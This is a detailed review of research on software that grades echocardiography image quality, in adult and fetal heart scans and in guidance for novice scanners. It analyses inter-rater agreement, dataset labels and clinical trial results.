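Software that grades image quality learns the standards of the hospital where it was trained. A team at Vall d'Hebron University Hospital in Barcelona tested how far those standards apply to images from elsewhere. For *Echocardiography image quality assessment*, the hospital's cardiologists graded thousands of local videos, then regraded 1,000 videos from CAMUS, the public French collection, which came with its own quality labels.

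### Three criteria with three levels

The team began with 15,000 anonymised scans from routine care and chose three criteria. For each video, a cardiologist picked one of three levels (0, 1 or 2) for each of these:

- how clearly the borders of the heart's structures are defined
- whether all the structures expected in the view are present
- whether the apex is foreshortened

Border definition concerns image quality, while foreshortening concerns view correctness. Completeness depends on both, since a structure can be missing because the probe was at the wrong angle or because a shadow hides it.

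The cardiologists graded 6,831 videos from 488 patients. Different cardiologists chose the same level for border definition in 56% of videos, for completeness in 48% and for foreshortening in 46%.

The team compared these grades with the overall quality staff had recorded for each scan at the time. Border definition was clearly related to the recorded quality (p < 0.001), but completeness (p = 0.86) and foreshortening (p = 0.44) were not. Staff apparently judge a scan mainly by how sharp it looks, so a program trained on such records could learn to score a sharp but foreshortened clip highly. However, the cardiologists agreed least about foreshortening, and inconsistent grading may have hidden a real relationship.

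### Correcting the percentages for chance

Two graders who choose among three levels at random, using each equally often, will agree on a third of the videos. If they both use one level for 60% of videos, another for 30% and the last for 10%, they will agree on 46% by chance (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). The same percent agreement can therefore mean very different things, as kappa shows:

| Criterion | Agreement between cardiologists | Kappa if levels are equally common | Kappa if levels split 60/30/10 |
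|---|---|---|---|
| Border definition | 56% | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Completeness | 48% | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Foreshortening | 46% | 0.19 | 0.00 |

The team did not publish kappa or the share of videos at each level, so the true values are unknown. Agreement was probably poor to fair, and for foreshortening it may have been little better than chance.

Linearly weighted kappa would also give half credit when two graders chose neighbouring levels. *A Frame-Level View and Image-Quality Annotation Tool for Fetal Echocardiography* (2026) uses this measure for quality grades. For view labels, which have no order, it reports ordinary kappa and Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure that is less sensitive to one label being much more common than the others.

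### What the models learned at home

The team trained one model per criterion on 5,256 of the local videos, using a single cardiologist's grades, and tested the models on 1,424 others. The models agreed with the cardiologists on 60% of videos for border definition, 54% for completeness and 53% for foreshortening.

These figures are slightly higher than the agreement between cardiologists, but that doesn't make the models better graders. A model can score well by choosing the most common level whenever its prediction is uncertain, and its grading doesn't vary from day to day as a cardiologist's can.

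When the team tested the models only against grades from the cardiologist who had trained them, agreement was 62%, 58% and 51%. The models therefore did not depend heavily on that person's habits. This cardiologist's inconsistency may also have limited agreement, given that the Vancouver cardiologist changed nearly half of his grades when he graded a second time.

Border definition was worse in patients with a higher BMI, both in the cardiologists' grades (p = 0.042) and in the model's (p = 0.001). Other studies also found larger patients harder to scan, though the one in Norwich did not.

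The cardiologists also gave lower border grades to patients with cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle (p = 0.028), but the model did not (p = 0.525). The team calls this a potential bias of the model. If the borders really were less clear, a quality gate based on the model would pass too many poor images from patients who particularly need an accurate EF.

The difference could instead come from the cardiologists. They can see that a heart is enlarged or beating weakly, and this may affect how they grade the image. Nazar and colleagues also found poorer scores in patients with enlarged ventricles and weakly moving walls, but their graders could see the hearts too and may have been influenced in the same way.

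The finding may also be a coincidence. The team looked at six patient characteristics and found no trend with age, sex, aortic stenosis (a narrowed valve) or irregular rhythm. With six independent comparisons, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is about 26% even if no real associations exist. Of the BMI and cardiomyopathy results, only the model's link with BMI is strong enough that chance is unlikely to explain it.

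### The same 1,000 videos, graded twice

The Barcelona cardiologists rated 60% of the CAMUS videos low quality, compared with 11% in the original labels. They therefore gave a low rating to at least 480 videos originally labeled medium or good. A quality gate that rejected every low-quality video would discard about 600 of the 1,000 videos under Barcelona's standard and about 115 under the original one.

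Barcelona's border grades matched the original labels for only 21% of videos, and its completeness grades for 35%. *Recovering Diagnostic Value* (Raja Babu, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) lists the original labels by view, totaling 505 good, 379 medium and 116 poor clips. If the 60% refers to border definition, chance would produce 22% to 27% agreement, so the observed 21% gives a kappa of zero or slightly less.

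The two groups could still rank the videos in the same order. Suppose they did, and Barcelona graded the worst 600 low, the next 306 medium and the best 94 high. The two groups would then give the same grade to the worst 116 videos and the best 94, which is 210 videos, or 21%.

If the graders differed only in strictness, a hospital could correct the difference by moving its threshold, but that would not work if they ranked the images differently. The published percentages fit either explanation, and a rank correlation would help distinguish them.

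The original labels also used a different criterion. *Deep Learning for Segmentation using an Open Large-Scale Dataset in 2D Echocardiography* (Leclerc, Smistad and colleagues, 2019), which introduced CAMUS, based them on one cardiologist's opinion. "Poor" meant that nobody could place the ventricle's borders or take measurements accurately enough for clinical use. A clip with several blurred borders can still avoid that label if an experienced reader can work out where they run.

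The operators in Saint-Étienne had optimised the CAMUS scans for measuring ejection fraction, so many clips cut off part of the left atrium. In some patients, operators could not get the recommended angle and recorded a five-chamber view instead of a four-chamber one. Such clips could score lower for completeness in Barcelona and still be good enough for measuring ejection fraction.

The paper's 19% figure for poor images counts patients (94 of 500), which may explain why it is higher than the 11% in the Barcelona study. If a patient was counted as poor when either clip was poor, 22 patients with two poor clips and 72 with one would account for all 116 poor clips.

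The team then ran its models on CAMUS and compared the results with the Barcelona cardiologists' grades of those videos. This tested the models on new images while keeping the grading standard the same. Agreement was 57% for border definition, close to the 60% on the team's own images, but only 19% for completeness.

The team calls the border model's score of 57% good. The model may have worked well on the new images, but the score is weak evidence that it did. If Barcelona graded 60% of the videos low for borders, a program that called every video low would have scored 60%. If the model used the three levels as often as the cardiologists did, its kappa was between about 0.10 and 0.23.

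The completeness result is worse than random guessing among the three levels, which would score 33%, so something about the French images must have pushed the model towards the wrong level. One possible cause is the missing parts of the left atrium, because the model had learned from routine scans that may have been framed differently.

### Training on public labels

CAMUS is free to download, so many outside groups have used the labels that its one cardiologist assigned. Raja Babu and colleagues call the labels clinically validated and use them to test whether image enhancement helps a program. A network trained on good images to tell two-chamber from four-chamber views correctly classified 100% of good test images and 82% of poor ones.

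The labels evidently capture something a network can detect. But a network trained on poor images was right for 100% of poor images and only 77% of good ones, so much of the drop comes from the mismatch between training and test images rather than information missing in the poor ones. The poor group was also small, with about 46 test frames.

In *Machine Learning and Deep Learning Methods for Fast and Accurate Assessment* (2024), Nazar, Nazar and Daniłowicz-Szymanowicz of Gdańsk trained quality classifiers on 4,090 single frames, 1,000 from CAMUS and 3,090 from Unity Imaging, a British collection. They wanted two classes of similar size, so they merged the medium CAMUS images with the poor ones. This made 49.5% of the CAMUS frames "poor", compared with 11.6% under the original labels and 60% in Barcelona.

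Unity had no quality labels, but experts had marked whether they could locate each structure. The team gave a structure 3 points if its position was clear, 1 if it was blurred and 0 if it was not fully in the picture. They labelled a frame good if its total was above the median for its view. This rule labels at least half the frames poor, however good the collection is. A cropped structure also scores lower than a blurred one, so the label mixes framing with image quality.

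The team compared neural networks with simpler programs that divide a frame into as many as 100 blocks and count how many pixels in each block have each level of brightness. The simpler programs did as well or better:

| Frames | Accuracy from always choosing the larger class | Accuracy of the best program | Kappa, calculated from the published counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMUS two-chamber | 57% | 76% | 0.50 |
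| CAMUS four-chamber | 58% | 74% | 0.47 |
| Unity parasternal long-axis | 65% | 83% | 0.59 |
| Unity four-chamber | 66% | 92% | 0.81 |

Nazar and colleagues suggest that accuracy was higher on Unity partly because scoring named structures is more objective than one cardiologist's impression. Unity also supplied about three times as many frames per view. Brightness counts may also detect framing easily, since cropping a structure changes which parts of the picture are dark. If so, the 92% figure would be weaker evidence that the method recognises blur.

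The figures may also be slightly too high, because the team tried six kinds of simple program with five block sizes and reported the best combination's results on the same data used to choose it. They could not combine the two collections to train one model, because "good" meant different things in each. Neither collection included a second set of quality grades, so they could not compare how well the programs agreed with a person and how well two people agreed with each other.

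### When the network and a clinician disagree

Sattar, Verdonk and colleagues (2024) used a second grader in *Enhanced Quality Assessment of Echocardiographic Images for Pulmonary Hypertension*. They studied Doppler images, which plot the speed of blood over time. Doctors use the peak speed of blood leaking back through the tricuspid valve, on the right side of the heart, to estimate pressure in the lung arteries. If the peak is faint, the estimate can be wrong.

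One expert reader graded 223 images from Stanford to train and validate the network. That reader and an independent one then both graded 148 test images. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Comparison | Same grade | Kappa | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network and reader 1, who graded the training images | 70% | 0.39 | 51% |
| Network and reader 2, who did not | 86% | 0.57 | 67% |
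| Reader 1 and reader 2 | 71% | 0.42 | 50% |

The network did better than reader 1, whose grades it had learned from, if reader 2's grades are taken as correct, but it only tied with reader 2 if reader 1's are. Sattar and colleagues' conclusion that the network did better than a clinical reader whose grades it had not seen is therefore true only in a limited sense.

The network seems to have agreed with reader 2 largely because both graded leniently. It rated more images as high quality than either reader did, and reader 1 was stricter than reader 2. Sattar and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians might then use poor images, and they want a trained clinician to confirm any image the network rates highly.

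### Ways to make better labels

Averaging the grades of several graders reduces random error. If the intraclass correlation between single graders is 0.5, the average of three graders has a reliability of 0.75, as long as their errors are independent. Averaging does not remove bias the graders share, so three strict cardiologists from one hospital would still produce strict labels. The graders need to come from different hospitals, and the developers should publish the separate grades so that others can see where the graders disagreed.

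Stated criteria make it easier to find out why graders differ. In *Regional quality estimation for echocardiography using deep learning*, the Trondheim group defined a "poor" region as one where at least 50% of the heart muscle or valve ring is visible, an "ok" region as one where at least 70% is visible, and a "good" region as one with a clear border along at least 80%. Their cardiologists still agreed only moderately. The Barcelona cardiologists also had named criteria and disagreed on about half the grades.

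More detailed scoring can help within one department. When Nazar and colleagues had readers rescore 120 images with their later point chart, the readers' total scores differed from one another by about 8% on average. Nobody has shown that readers at another hospital would give the same totals, and the chart takes too long for routine use.

Some criteria refer directly to what the image will be used for. *EchoVQA* (Bellos, 2026) describes experts sorting four-chamber images by whether measuring ejection fraction is readily feasible, generally feasible or typically not feasible. This is closer to what a doctor needs to know, but it is still the experts' opinion and doesn't test whether ejection fraction can be measured. It also puts off-axis and blurred images in the same low category, although an operator would correct them differently.

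Grading images by their effect on a measurement replaces that opinion with an observed error. In the CAMUS results, a "poor" label did not mean that a program would fail. Leclerc and colleagues left poor images out of their main results, but on those images the networks' outlines of the ventricle's inner border were on average only 2.2 mm from the cardiologist's. On better images, the networks' outlines were on average 1.6 to 1.9 mm away, and different cardiologists' outlines were 2.2 to 4.0 mm apart. However, the true border may be uncertain in a poor image, and the networks had learned from the same cardiologist's tracings.

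In *Effect of image quality on automated evaluation of the left-sided heart volumes*, Kažukauskienė (2025) tested software on 240 patients from five centres. In the two-chamber view, the software produced a volume for the full ventricle from 45% of poor images and 100% of optimal ones. Its agreement with cardiologists also improved with image quality, but differed little or not at all between fair and optimal images. If this holds for other software, it matters much more that graders agree on which images are unusable than on which are "good" or "excellent".

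In *Performance of human expert and AI measurements*, Jevsikov, Stowell and colleagues (2025) made images worse on purpose. They took parasternal images from 30 patients, set the correct measurements from nine experts' readings, and added increasingly strong ghost images of other patients' hearts. Average errors in the width of the left ventricle rose as follows:

| Image | Expert error | AI error |
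|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.2 mm | 2.5 mm |
| Degraded, step 1 | 2.5 mm | 2.5 mm |
| Degraded, step 2 | 3.1 mm | 2.7 mm |
| Degraded, step 3 | 3.6 mm | 3.0 mm |
| Degraded, step 4 | 5.3 mm | 3.9 mm |
| Degraded, step 5 | 9.6 mm | 8.0 mm |

Because the heart is the same at every step, the rising error can't be due to sicker patients. The table also shows that the right threshold depends on who is measuring. If a hospital accepted an average error of up to 4 mm, images at step 4 would be good enough for the AI but not for the experts. However, ghost images are an artificial kind of damage, and the experiment did not cover foreshortening or EF.

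Labeling images by the size of their EF error also requires a reliable reference EF. Leclerc and colleagues had three cardiologists trace the same 40 patients, all with good or medium images, under a shared written protocol. The first cardiologist's EF values differed from one colleague's by an average of 9 percentage points and from the other's by 13. The labels would therefore depend on whose EF counted as correct. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem in *Artificial Intelligence Aids Cardiac Image Quality Assessment for Improving Precision* by using cardiac MRI as the reference.

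The Barcelona group has also begun to study how image quality relates to measurement accuracy. In *Artificial intelligence for automatic echocardiography image view detection and left ventricle segmentation* (2025), its software outlined the ventricle less accurately in low-quality images and in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. The software underestimated EF by an average of 12 percentage points in the local patients but only 2.2 points on CAMUS. Its estimates correlated weakly with the reference values in both (0.39 and 0.31).

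Image quality alone probably doesn't explain such weak results, because the networks that Leclerc and colleagues trained on CAMUS reached correlations of about 0.8 on its good and medium images. Those networks calculated EF from two views, while the Barcelona software used only the four-chamber view. A speaker from Vall d'Hebron presented *Automatic echocardiographic image quality assessment*, a talk about how image quality affects AI and human measurements, at the European Society of Cardiology's congress on 28 August 2026.

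## Fetal heart scans: automatic image selection compared with clinicians' choices

Some software for adult and fetal heart scans uses its quality scores to choose which images to keep. The fetal version is designed for the detailed scan that many health services offer at 18 to 22 weeks of pregnancy. At that stage each ventricle is about a centimetre long, and a clear view may last only a moment before the fetus moves.

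The heart part of this scan is meant to find congenital heart disease, or heart defects present from birth, which affects about 9 in 1,000 newborns. *A Frame-Level View and Image-Quality Annotation Tool for Fetal Echocardiography* cites prenatal detection rates of 13% to 87% for the most serious defects, depending on the screening programme. Sonographers miss defects when they skip a view, record it badly or at the wrong angle, or misread a good image. Better image selection could help with all of these except misreading.

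### Grading the structures in each frame

*AI supported fetal echocardiography with quality assessment* (Taksoee-Vester, Mikolaj and colleagues, 2024) describes software from Copenhagen that is designed to grade frames as they appear and save the best one for each of eight standard views, called planes. These include the four-chamber view, views of the outflow tracts through which blood leaves the ventricles, and the three-vessel and trachea view, which shows the large vessels beside the windpipe.

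The team trained the software on 5,363 images from 2,551 pregnancies at seven Danish hospitals. 2,737 of the images showed the heart, and a trainee in obstetrics outlined up to 28 kinds of structure on them. The trainee discussed doubtful cases with a fetal medicine expert. The other 2,626 did not show the heart. The team added them because an earlier version of the software had outlined heart structures in images that contained none.

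The quality score runs from 1 to 10 and reflects how well the structures can be seen. A perfectly visible outline scores 10, a partly shadowed or blurred structure 5, and an invisible outline 1. The network learned to predict this score and the outlines together. The software selects the frame that contains the structures required for the view and has the highest score. The score therefore mainly measures image quality, and the list of required structures partly checks whether the view is correct.

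The software's accuracy in finding structures was 0.91 on all the test images and 0.97 on those with above-average scores. These figures don't measure how precisely it traced the borders. A structure counted as found if the software's outline and the trainee's had a Dice score of at least 0.5, a much looser threshold than the 0.8 used in the Trondheim archive study.

Accuracy differed most between good and poor images in the hardest view, the three-vessel and trachea view. It was 0.74 overall and 0.92 in above-average images, compared with 0.95 and 0.98 for the four-chamber view. High accuracy on above-average images was to be expected, because the team kept adding training images until the software reached 90% accuracy on such images.

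### Which image clinicians preferred

In autumn 2022 the team recorded 100 complete routine scans at two hospitals, about 4.7 million frames in all, and had the software choose images from the recordings. Sonographers and fetal medicine experts then compared its choices with the images the original sonographers had saved, without knowing which was which. They judged 192 pairs, 24 for each view, with 10 to 17 people voting on each view.

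Clinicians rated the two images equal in quality in 44.8% of the 2,571 votes, preferred the sonographer's image in 36.5% and preferred the software's in 18.7%. When they had a preference, they chose the sonographer's image about two times in three. They agreed only moderately with one another (average kappa 0.42). Several votes on the same pair are not independent evidence, but the paper's other counts imply that the sonographer's image won about 72 pairs and the software's about 30, a gap too large to be chance.

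The sonographers had an advantage because they could centre and adjust an image before saving it, whereas the software had to take frames from a scan that nobody was adjusting for automatic selection. When clinicians preferred the sonographers' images, those images were better centred. The software's images had better gain and magnification when clinicians chose them instead.

The image clinicians preferred tended to have the higher quality score, which is good evidence that the score reflects something they value. But the software was supposed to keep the highest-scoring frame, so it is puzzling that clinicians sometimes preferred the sonographer's image. The software may have failed to recognise the view in some of the best frames, or the sonographer may have improved the image just before saving it.

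The score was least reliable on poor images. Two fetal medicine consultants checked a sample of 12 images per view and agreed less often with the outlines and the scores when the score was low. In the pairs where clinicians preferred one image, the average score was only 3.4. A quality gate rejects images with low scores, so a hospital would need those scores to be more reliable before using them this way.

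### When a score measures what the model finds easy

Like the Guangdong score, a score learned alongside a model's outlines may measure how easy an image is for that model rather than how useful it is to a doctor.

This objection applies only partly to the Copenhagen score. The score comes from a trainee's grades of how visible the structures are, and clinicians' preferences matched it without relying on the model's outlines. But the same trainee also drew the outlines, and one network predicts both the outlines and the grades. The clinicians' preferences are therefore better evidence for the score than the rise in accuracy from 0.91 to 0.97.

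Saeed, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Image quality assessment by overlapping task-specific and task-agnostic measures*, studied a score that depends entirely on a model's performance. Using prostate MRI scans from 850 patients, they trained one network to outline tumours and a second to give each image a quality score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the second network to minimise this quantity:

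average of (outlining error × quality score)

The average score has to stay above a fixed minimum, or the network could score every image 0. It therefore learns to give low scores to images on which the first network does badly, whatever the reason.

Rejecting the lowest-scoring 10% of images raised the average Dice score for tumours from 0.354 to 0.415. However, the rejected images included both badly recorded scans and clear scans of tumours that were hard to distinguish from the surrounding tissue. Repeating the scan may fix a bad recording, but a tumour that is hard to distinguish needs another expert's opinion or a biopsy.

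To separate the two, Saeed and colleagues added a score based on how well another network could compress and rebuild the image. Noise and unusual artefacts are hard to rebuild. Rejecting images on this score alone raised the Dice score only to 0.367, but combining the two scores helped identify the scans that needed repeating.

In fetal screening, a difficult case may be a heart with a defect the scan is meant to find, which can include a very small chamber or a vessel in the wrong place. If heart defects were as common among the 2,551 Danish pregnancies as among births generally, only about 23 fetuses had one, spread over many types of defect. A model with so few examples could give images of an abnormal heart a low score and save a frame in which the heart looks more normal. The team did not test for this.

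*Role of AI-assisted automated cardiac biometrics in screening for fetal coarctation* (Taksoee-Vester, Mikolaj and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, shows how such a score can affect a diagnostic result. The study compared automatic heart measurements between 73 fetuses with coarctation, a narrowing of the main artery from the heart, and 7,300 healthy ones. Measurements from two views correctly identified 90.4% of the affected fetuses and 88.9% of the healthy ones.

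The software's quality score had helped select the images of healthy fetuses but not those of affected fetuses. Among the affected fetuses, a person had to correct the outlines in 24.7% of four-chamber images and 52.1% of three-vessel images. None of the images of healthy fetuses that the team inspected needed correction. The researchers attribute the errors to older, poorer images, and the affected fetuses' mothers also had a higher average BMI. Abnormal anatomy could have contributed too, and the study's design cannot separate these causes.

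The 88.9% therefore applies to healthy fetuses with good images, and false alarms could be more common in routine scans. The researchers calculate that even at 88.9%, only about one in 300 fetuses flagged in general screening (0.33%) would have coarctation.

### Choosing images during a live scan

A London group tested automatic image selection during live scans and found that the automatically saved images were worse than manually saved ones. An earlier review involving the group, *Artificial intelligence, fetal echocardiography, and congenital heart disease*, had suggested they might be better. The group later tried a quality score that does not depend on outlines.

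Day and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence to Assist in the Screening Fetal Anomaly Ultrasound Scan (PROMETHEUS)*, had 58 sonographers scan 78 pregnant women, 26 of them carrying a fetus with a known heart defect. Each woman had one ordinary scan and one in which software saved the images. The researchers randomly assigned sonographers to a method. Sonographers using the software could see how many images it had saved for each view, and afterwards they chose the final image from up to nine candidates.

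The version used in the trial ranked images by sharpness, magnification, centring and how late in the scan they appeared. After the trial, the team applied a new quality model to the same recordings. Experts had labelled one image per view from 1,457 earlier scans, marking specific features and whether the image was clinically acceptable. The model predicts these features and weights each by the strength of its association with acceptability. It also favours images that differ from those already selected, so that the nine candidates are not near-copies.

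Other experts, who did not know how each image had been obtained, judged these shares of the heart images clinically acceptable:

| View | Saved by sonographer | Software in the live trial | Quality model applied later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-chamber | 67% | 47% | 70% |
| Left outflow tract | 67% | 53% | 44% |
| Right outflow tract | 79% | 51% | 67% |
| Three-vessel and trachea | 74% | 51% | 65% |

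Across the four views, 72% of the images chosen by sonographers were acceptable, compared with 51% for the live software and 62% with the quality model, which closed about half the gap. Results for the left outflow tract got worse with the model, though each percentage comes from only about 43 images. Some of the improvement may be due to who chose the final image, because an experienced research sonographer picked from the new model's candidates, while the trial's own sonographers had picked from the live software's.

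### Labelling every frame

Software that selects frames from a moving scan needs examples of good and bad frames within the same clip. In November 2026, a team in Nebraska published the Cardiologist Annotation Tool for labelling these frames. It plays a clip while the user presses keys to record the view and a quality grade from 0 (not adequately visible) to 2 (clearly visible). Each label applies until the user changes it, so users don't have to type frame numbers into a spreadsheet.

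The team took 25 fetal heart studies that experts had labelled in a spreadsheet and had experts relabel them with the tool three to five months later. Of the 1,746 spreadsheet-labelled files, 6.2% contained a serious data-entry error, such as two different views assigned to the same frames or frames left without a label. Errors affected 10.9% of files from fetuses with heart defects, which are the scarcest and most valuable training data, and 3.4% of files from normal fetuses. Longer clips explained part of the difference, and harder cases or different annotators may explain more.

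The tool prevents conflicting and missing labels, but not wrong ones. If a user overlooks a change of view, the old label continues into the new view. A spreadsheet check could have found a gap in the labels, but this incorrect label looks valid.

Experts were much less consistent in grading quality than in identifying views. They gave 78.5% of frames the same view label in both rounds (kappa 0.64). Among frames labelled as the same target view both times, only 60.4% also received the same quality grade (weighted kappa 0.31). The experts were mostly different in each round, so the disagreement reflects both the people and the method. The team concludes that graders need clearer guidelines and calibration, which software changes cannot replace.

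Six medical students also labelled one normal scan with each method. They labelled about 1.7 times as many frames correctly per minute with the tool as with a spreadsheet, but were no more accurate (median 59.0% of frames, against 58.3%). Labelling was faster partly because the tool automatically fills in frames between key presses. The experts had created the reference labels with the tool, which may have favoured it slightly.

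### Missed heart defects

The Copenhagen study did not measure whether automatic selection helps doctors find heart defects. Only about one fetus in its 100 recorded scans would be expected to have a defect. The software saved a useful view of the aortic arch, the curved part of the body's main artery, in 31% of scans where the sonographer had not saved one. That view is optional in Danish screening, and someone would still have to look at the extra image to find a defect.

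In the London trial, sonographers found 21 of the 26 heart defects with the software and 20 without it. The trial was only large enough to rule out a drop in detection of about 25 percentage points, and the new quality model was not yet in use. Doctors had already found all the defects, so the trial provides little evidence about those that screening usually misses. Worse saved images did not noticeably reduce detection, probably because sonographers judge from the moving picture.

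Saved images matter more when a second person checks the scan. In *Video Clip Extraction From Fetal Ultrasound Scans Using Artificial Intelligence*, Day, Venturini and colleagues (2025) took the nine highest-scoring frames for each heart view and made a five-second clip around each. Five experts reviewed clips from 48 of the trial's fetuses, half of them with defects. Adding their review of the clips to the original manual scan raised the share of defects found from 79.2% to 97.5%. Adding a review of the sonographers' still images instead raised it to 89.2%.

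The share of healthy fetuses correctly cleared fell from 91.7% to 76.7% with the clips. If these rates held in ordinary screening, experts using the clips to review 1,000 pregnancies would find one or two more heart defects and refer about 150 more healthy fetuses to a specialist. The false-alarm rate might be lower in practice, because half the cases in the study were abnormal, which may have made the experts more suspicious. The study did not compare high-scoring clips with clips chosen in another way, so the benefit may come from video in general rather than the quality score.

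A larger British trial has been recruiting since April 2026. According to its entry in the ISRCTN public trial register, *Fetal ultrasound randomised trial of AI-assisted workflow for anomaly detection* (2026), it will randomly assign about 9,566 pregnant women to an ordinary scan or to an AI-assisted scan followed by an AI-assisted second review. One of its main outcomes is the share of all birth defects found, checked against diagnoses after birth. At the usual rate, each group would include at most about 43 fetuses with heart defects, so the result for hearts alone will be imprecise. The trial is due to finish in June 2027.

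## Quality feedback for novice scanners and its approval in the United States

In the fetal studies, trained sonographers held the probe and software selected from their images. Guidance software for adult hearts shows a quality score while the user, who may never have scanned a patient before, can still move the probe. In 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first program of this kind, Caption Guidance, made by Caption Health, a Californian start-up formerly called Bay Labs.

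Separate evidence is needed to show that novices using guidance software record adequate images, that the software's quality meter agrees with experts, and that doctors diagnose patients more accurately as a result. *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a 2026 review of AI guidance for bedside ultrasound, reports that most studies measure whether experts consider the images adequate. Such a study can have positive results even if the meter is unreliable or diagnoses are no more accurate.

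### From the meter to a saved clip

According to the FDA's review summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Caption Guidance* (2020), the program uses a neural network to estimate the probe's pose (its position and angle) in each frame relative to the ideal pose for the view. A quality meter on the screen shows how useful a clip recorded at that moment would probably be for diagnosis. Alongside the meter, the program suggests the movement a sonographer would make next.

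When the predicted quality is high enough for diagnosis, the program records a clip automatically. If the predicted quality never gets that high, the operator can request the best clip so far, because the program scores the images throughout the scan.

The meter reflects both whether the view is correct and how good the image is. Caption Health tested it partly on how well it predicted image quality at the current probe pose compared with the ideal one. If a patient's lungs block the ultrasound, the meter may stay low even at the ideal pose, and the best clip so far may still be too poor to use.

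UltraSight, a competing program, works similarly. Kumar, Baum and colleagues explain in *Limited echocardiogram acquisition by novice clinicians aided with deep learning* (2025) that the program analyses 15 to 30 frames a second and produces three results for each: the name of the view, a quality estimate and a suggested correction to the probe's position. The correction can combine shifts in three directions with rotations around three axes.

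The developers trained UltraSight on more than 50,000 echocardiogram studies labelled by cardiologists and sonographers. The training penalty for a wrong movement suggestion is the square of the error, so doubling the error quadruples the penalty. The training for quality grading takes the order of the grades into account.

Suggested movements partly address the complaint by Ferraz and colleagues that a quality score alone does not show the operator how to improve the picture. They also introduce a new kind of error, since the program can correctly recognise a poor picture and still suggest the wrong movement.

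### Eight nurses and 240 patients

Caption Health's main trial, which Narang and colleagues published in 2021, tested the program with eight registered nurses who had never scanned before. They had two days of training, including five to six hours of teaching and practice. Each nurse then used the program to record ten views in each of 30 patients. A trained sonographer scanned the same patients with the same type of machine but without the program.

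Five cardiologists judged whether each whole exam contained enough information to answer ten clinical questions. A panel of five also graded every clip on the American College of Emergency Physicians' five-level scale, the one that the Guangdong group later adapted. The trial's four primary endpoints were the shares of nurses' exams good enough to judge these things by eye:

- the size of the left ventricle (98.8%)
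- how well the left ventricle pumps (98.8%)
- the size of the right ventricle (92.5%)
- whether a significant amount of fluid surrounds the heart (98.8%)

All four results met the targets set in advance. Fewer of the nurses' exams were good enough for some other assessments. Only 57.5% were good enough to judge the size of the inferior vena cava, the large vein that returns blood from the lower body, and 83.3% were good enough to assess the tricuspid valve.

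The results for single clips were also lower and varied widely between views:

| View | Nurses' clips of diagnostic quality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Parasternal short-axis, at the papillary muscles | 92.9% | 89.1% to 96.7% |
| Parasternal long-axis | 92.1% | 87.9% to 96.3% |
| Apical four-chamber | 88.8% | 81.5% to 96.0% |
| Apical three-chamber | 80.0% | 70.4% to 89.7% |
| Apical five-chamber | 78.8% | 66.9% to 90.6% |
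| Four-chamber, from below the ribs | 76.3% | 70.2% to 82.3% |
| Parasternal short-axis, at the mitral valve | 75.8% | 70.7% to 80.9% |
| Apical two-chamber | 71.3% | 61.6% to 80.9% |
| Parasternal short-axis, at the aortic valve | 66.3% | 59.0% to 73.5% |
| Inferior vena cava, from below the ribs | 59.2% | 43.1% to 75.2% |

A cardiologist can judge the left ventricle by eye from whichever views came out well, so an exam can be adequate even if several of its clips are poor. But the biplane method of calculating EF needs both the four-chamber and the two-chamber view, and the cardiologists considered both good enough in only 70.4% of the nurses' exams. The two-chamber view alone was good enough in almost the same percentage, so nearly all the exams that fell short lacked a good enough two-chamber view.

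The company also ran the exams through AutoEF, its program for measuring EF. AutoEF gave a result for 65.5% of the nurses' exams and 85.1% of the sonographers'. About a third of the nurses' exams therefore gave no automated EF, even though nearly all were good enough for a doctor to see roughly how well the heart was pumping. When AutoEF measured both of a patient's exams, the results differed by an average of 4.0 percentage points. This is good agreement, but it applies only to patients whose images passed AutoEF's own quality check.

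Simple measurements from the parasternal long-axis view were easier. In 92% of patients, at least two of three sonographers considered the nurses' clips suitable for measuring the left ventricle's width and wall thickness. Measurements on the nurses' clips differed from those on the sonographers' clips about as much as the three people measuring differed from one another.

### No nurses scanned without the program

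The trial compared nurses guided by the program with sonographers who scanned without it. No equally trained nurses scanned without the program, so the trial can't separate the effect of the guidance from that of the training. It does show that nurses with both usually obtained adequate images.

The evidence on diagnosis is indirect. Cardiologists drew the same conclusion from a nurse's exam and a sonographer's exam of the same patient in 92.5% to 99.6% of cases for the four main questions, and in 83.2% to 95.2% for the other questions. Agreement can be high just because a finding is rare. If 3% of patients had fluid around the heart and the nurses' exams never showed it, the two sets of exams could still agree 97% of the time.

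*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a narrative review for sonographers, notes that the 98.8% figure is based on experts' judgments of whether the images were adequate for a few questions answered by eye. It adds that the trial did not measure diagnostic accuracy, time to diagnosis or what happened to patients, and that it used two hospitals and one make of ultrasound machine.

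The FDA's summary gives no separate results for heavier patients. *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound* also used Caption Health's guidance, and larger patients in that study were much less likely to have a usable apical image. The study calculated EF from the parasternal long-axis view, using a formula that estimates the ventricle's volume from its width. This avoids the need for apical views, but the formula assumes that the ventricle has a regular shape, and a heart attack can change that shape.

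### What automatic recording shows about the meter

Automatically recorded clips allow a direct check of the meter, because the program records only clips it scores as good enough. In the nurse trial, the program recorded 46.2% of the nurses' clips automatically, and cardiologists rated 93.8% of those clips diagnostic.

The figures also suggest that about 65% of the clips the program did not record automatically were diagnostic. If there were ten clips for each of the 240 patients, the results by view imply that about 1,876 of the 2,400 were diagnostic. The program recorded about 1,109 automatically, and about 1,040 of those were diagnostic. That leaves about 836 diagnostic clips among the other 1,291.

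The program's threshold therefore separated better clips from worse ones, but it was strict. About 45% of the clips that cardiologists accepted had not triggered automatic recording. The nurse may have saved some of these before the program could, but a hospital that kept only automatically recorded clips would probably lose many usable ones.

Caption Health had earlier tested the program with trained sonographers on 50 patients. Three cardiologists rated 97.85% of the automatically recorded clips diagnostic. The FDA's summary wrongly calls this high specificity, which is the share of poor clips that the program declined to record. Sonographers produce few poor clips with or without guidance, so most of the recorded clips would have been diagnostic even if the meter had been only slightly informative.

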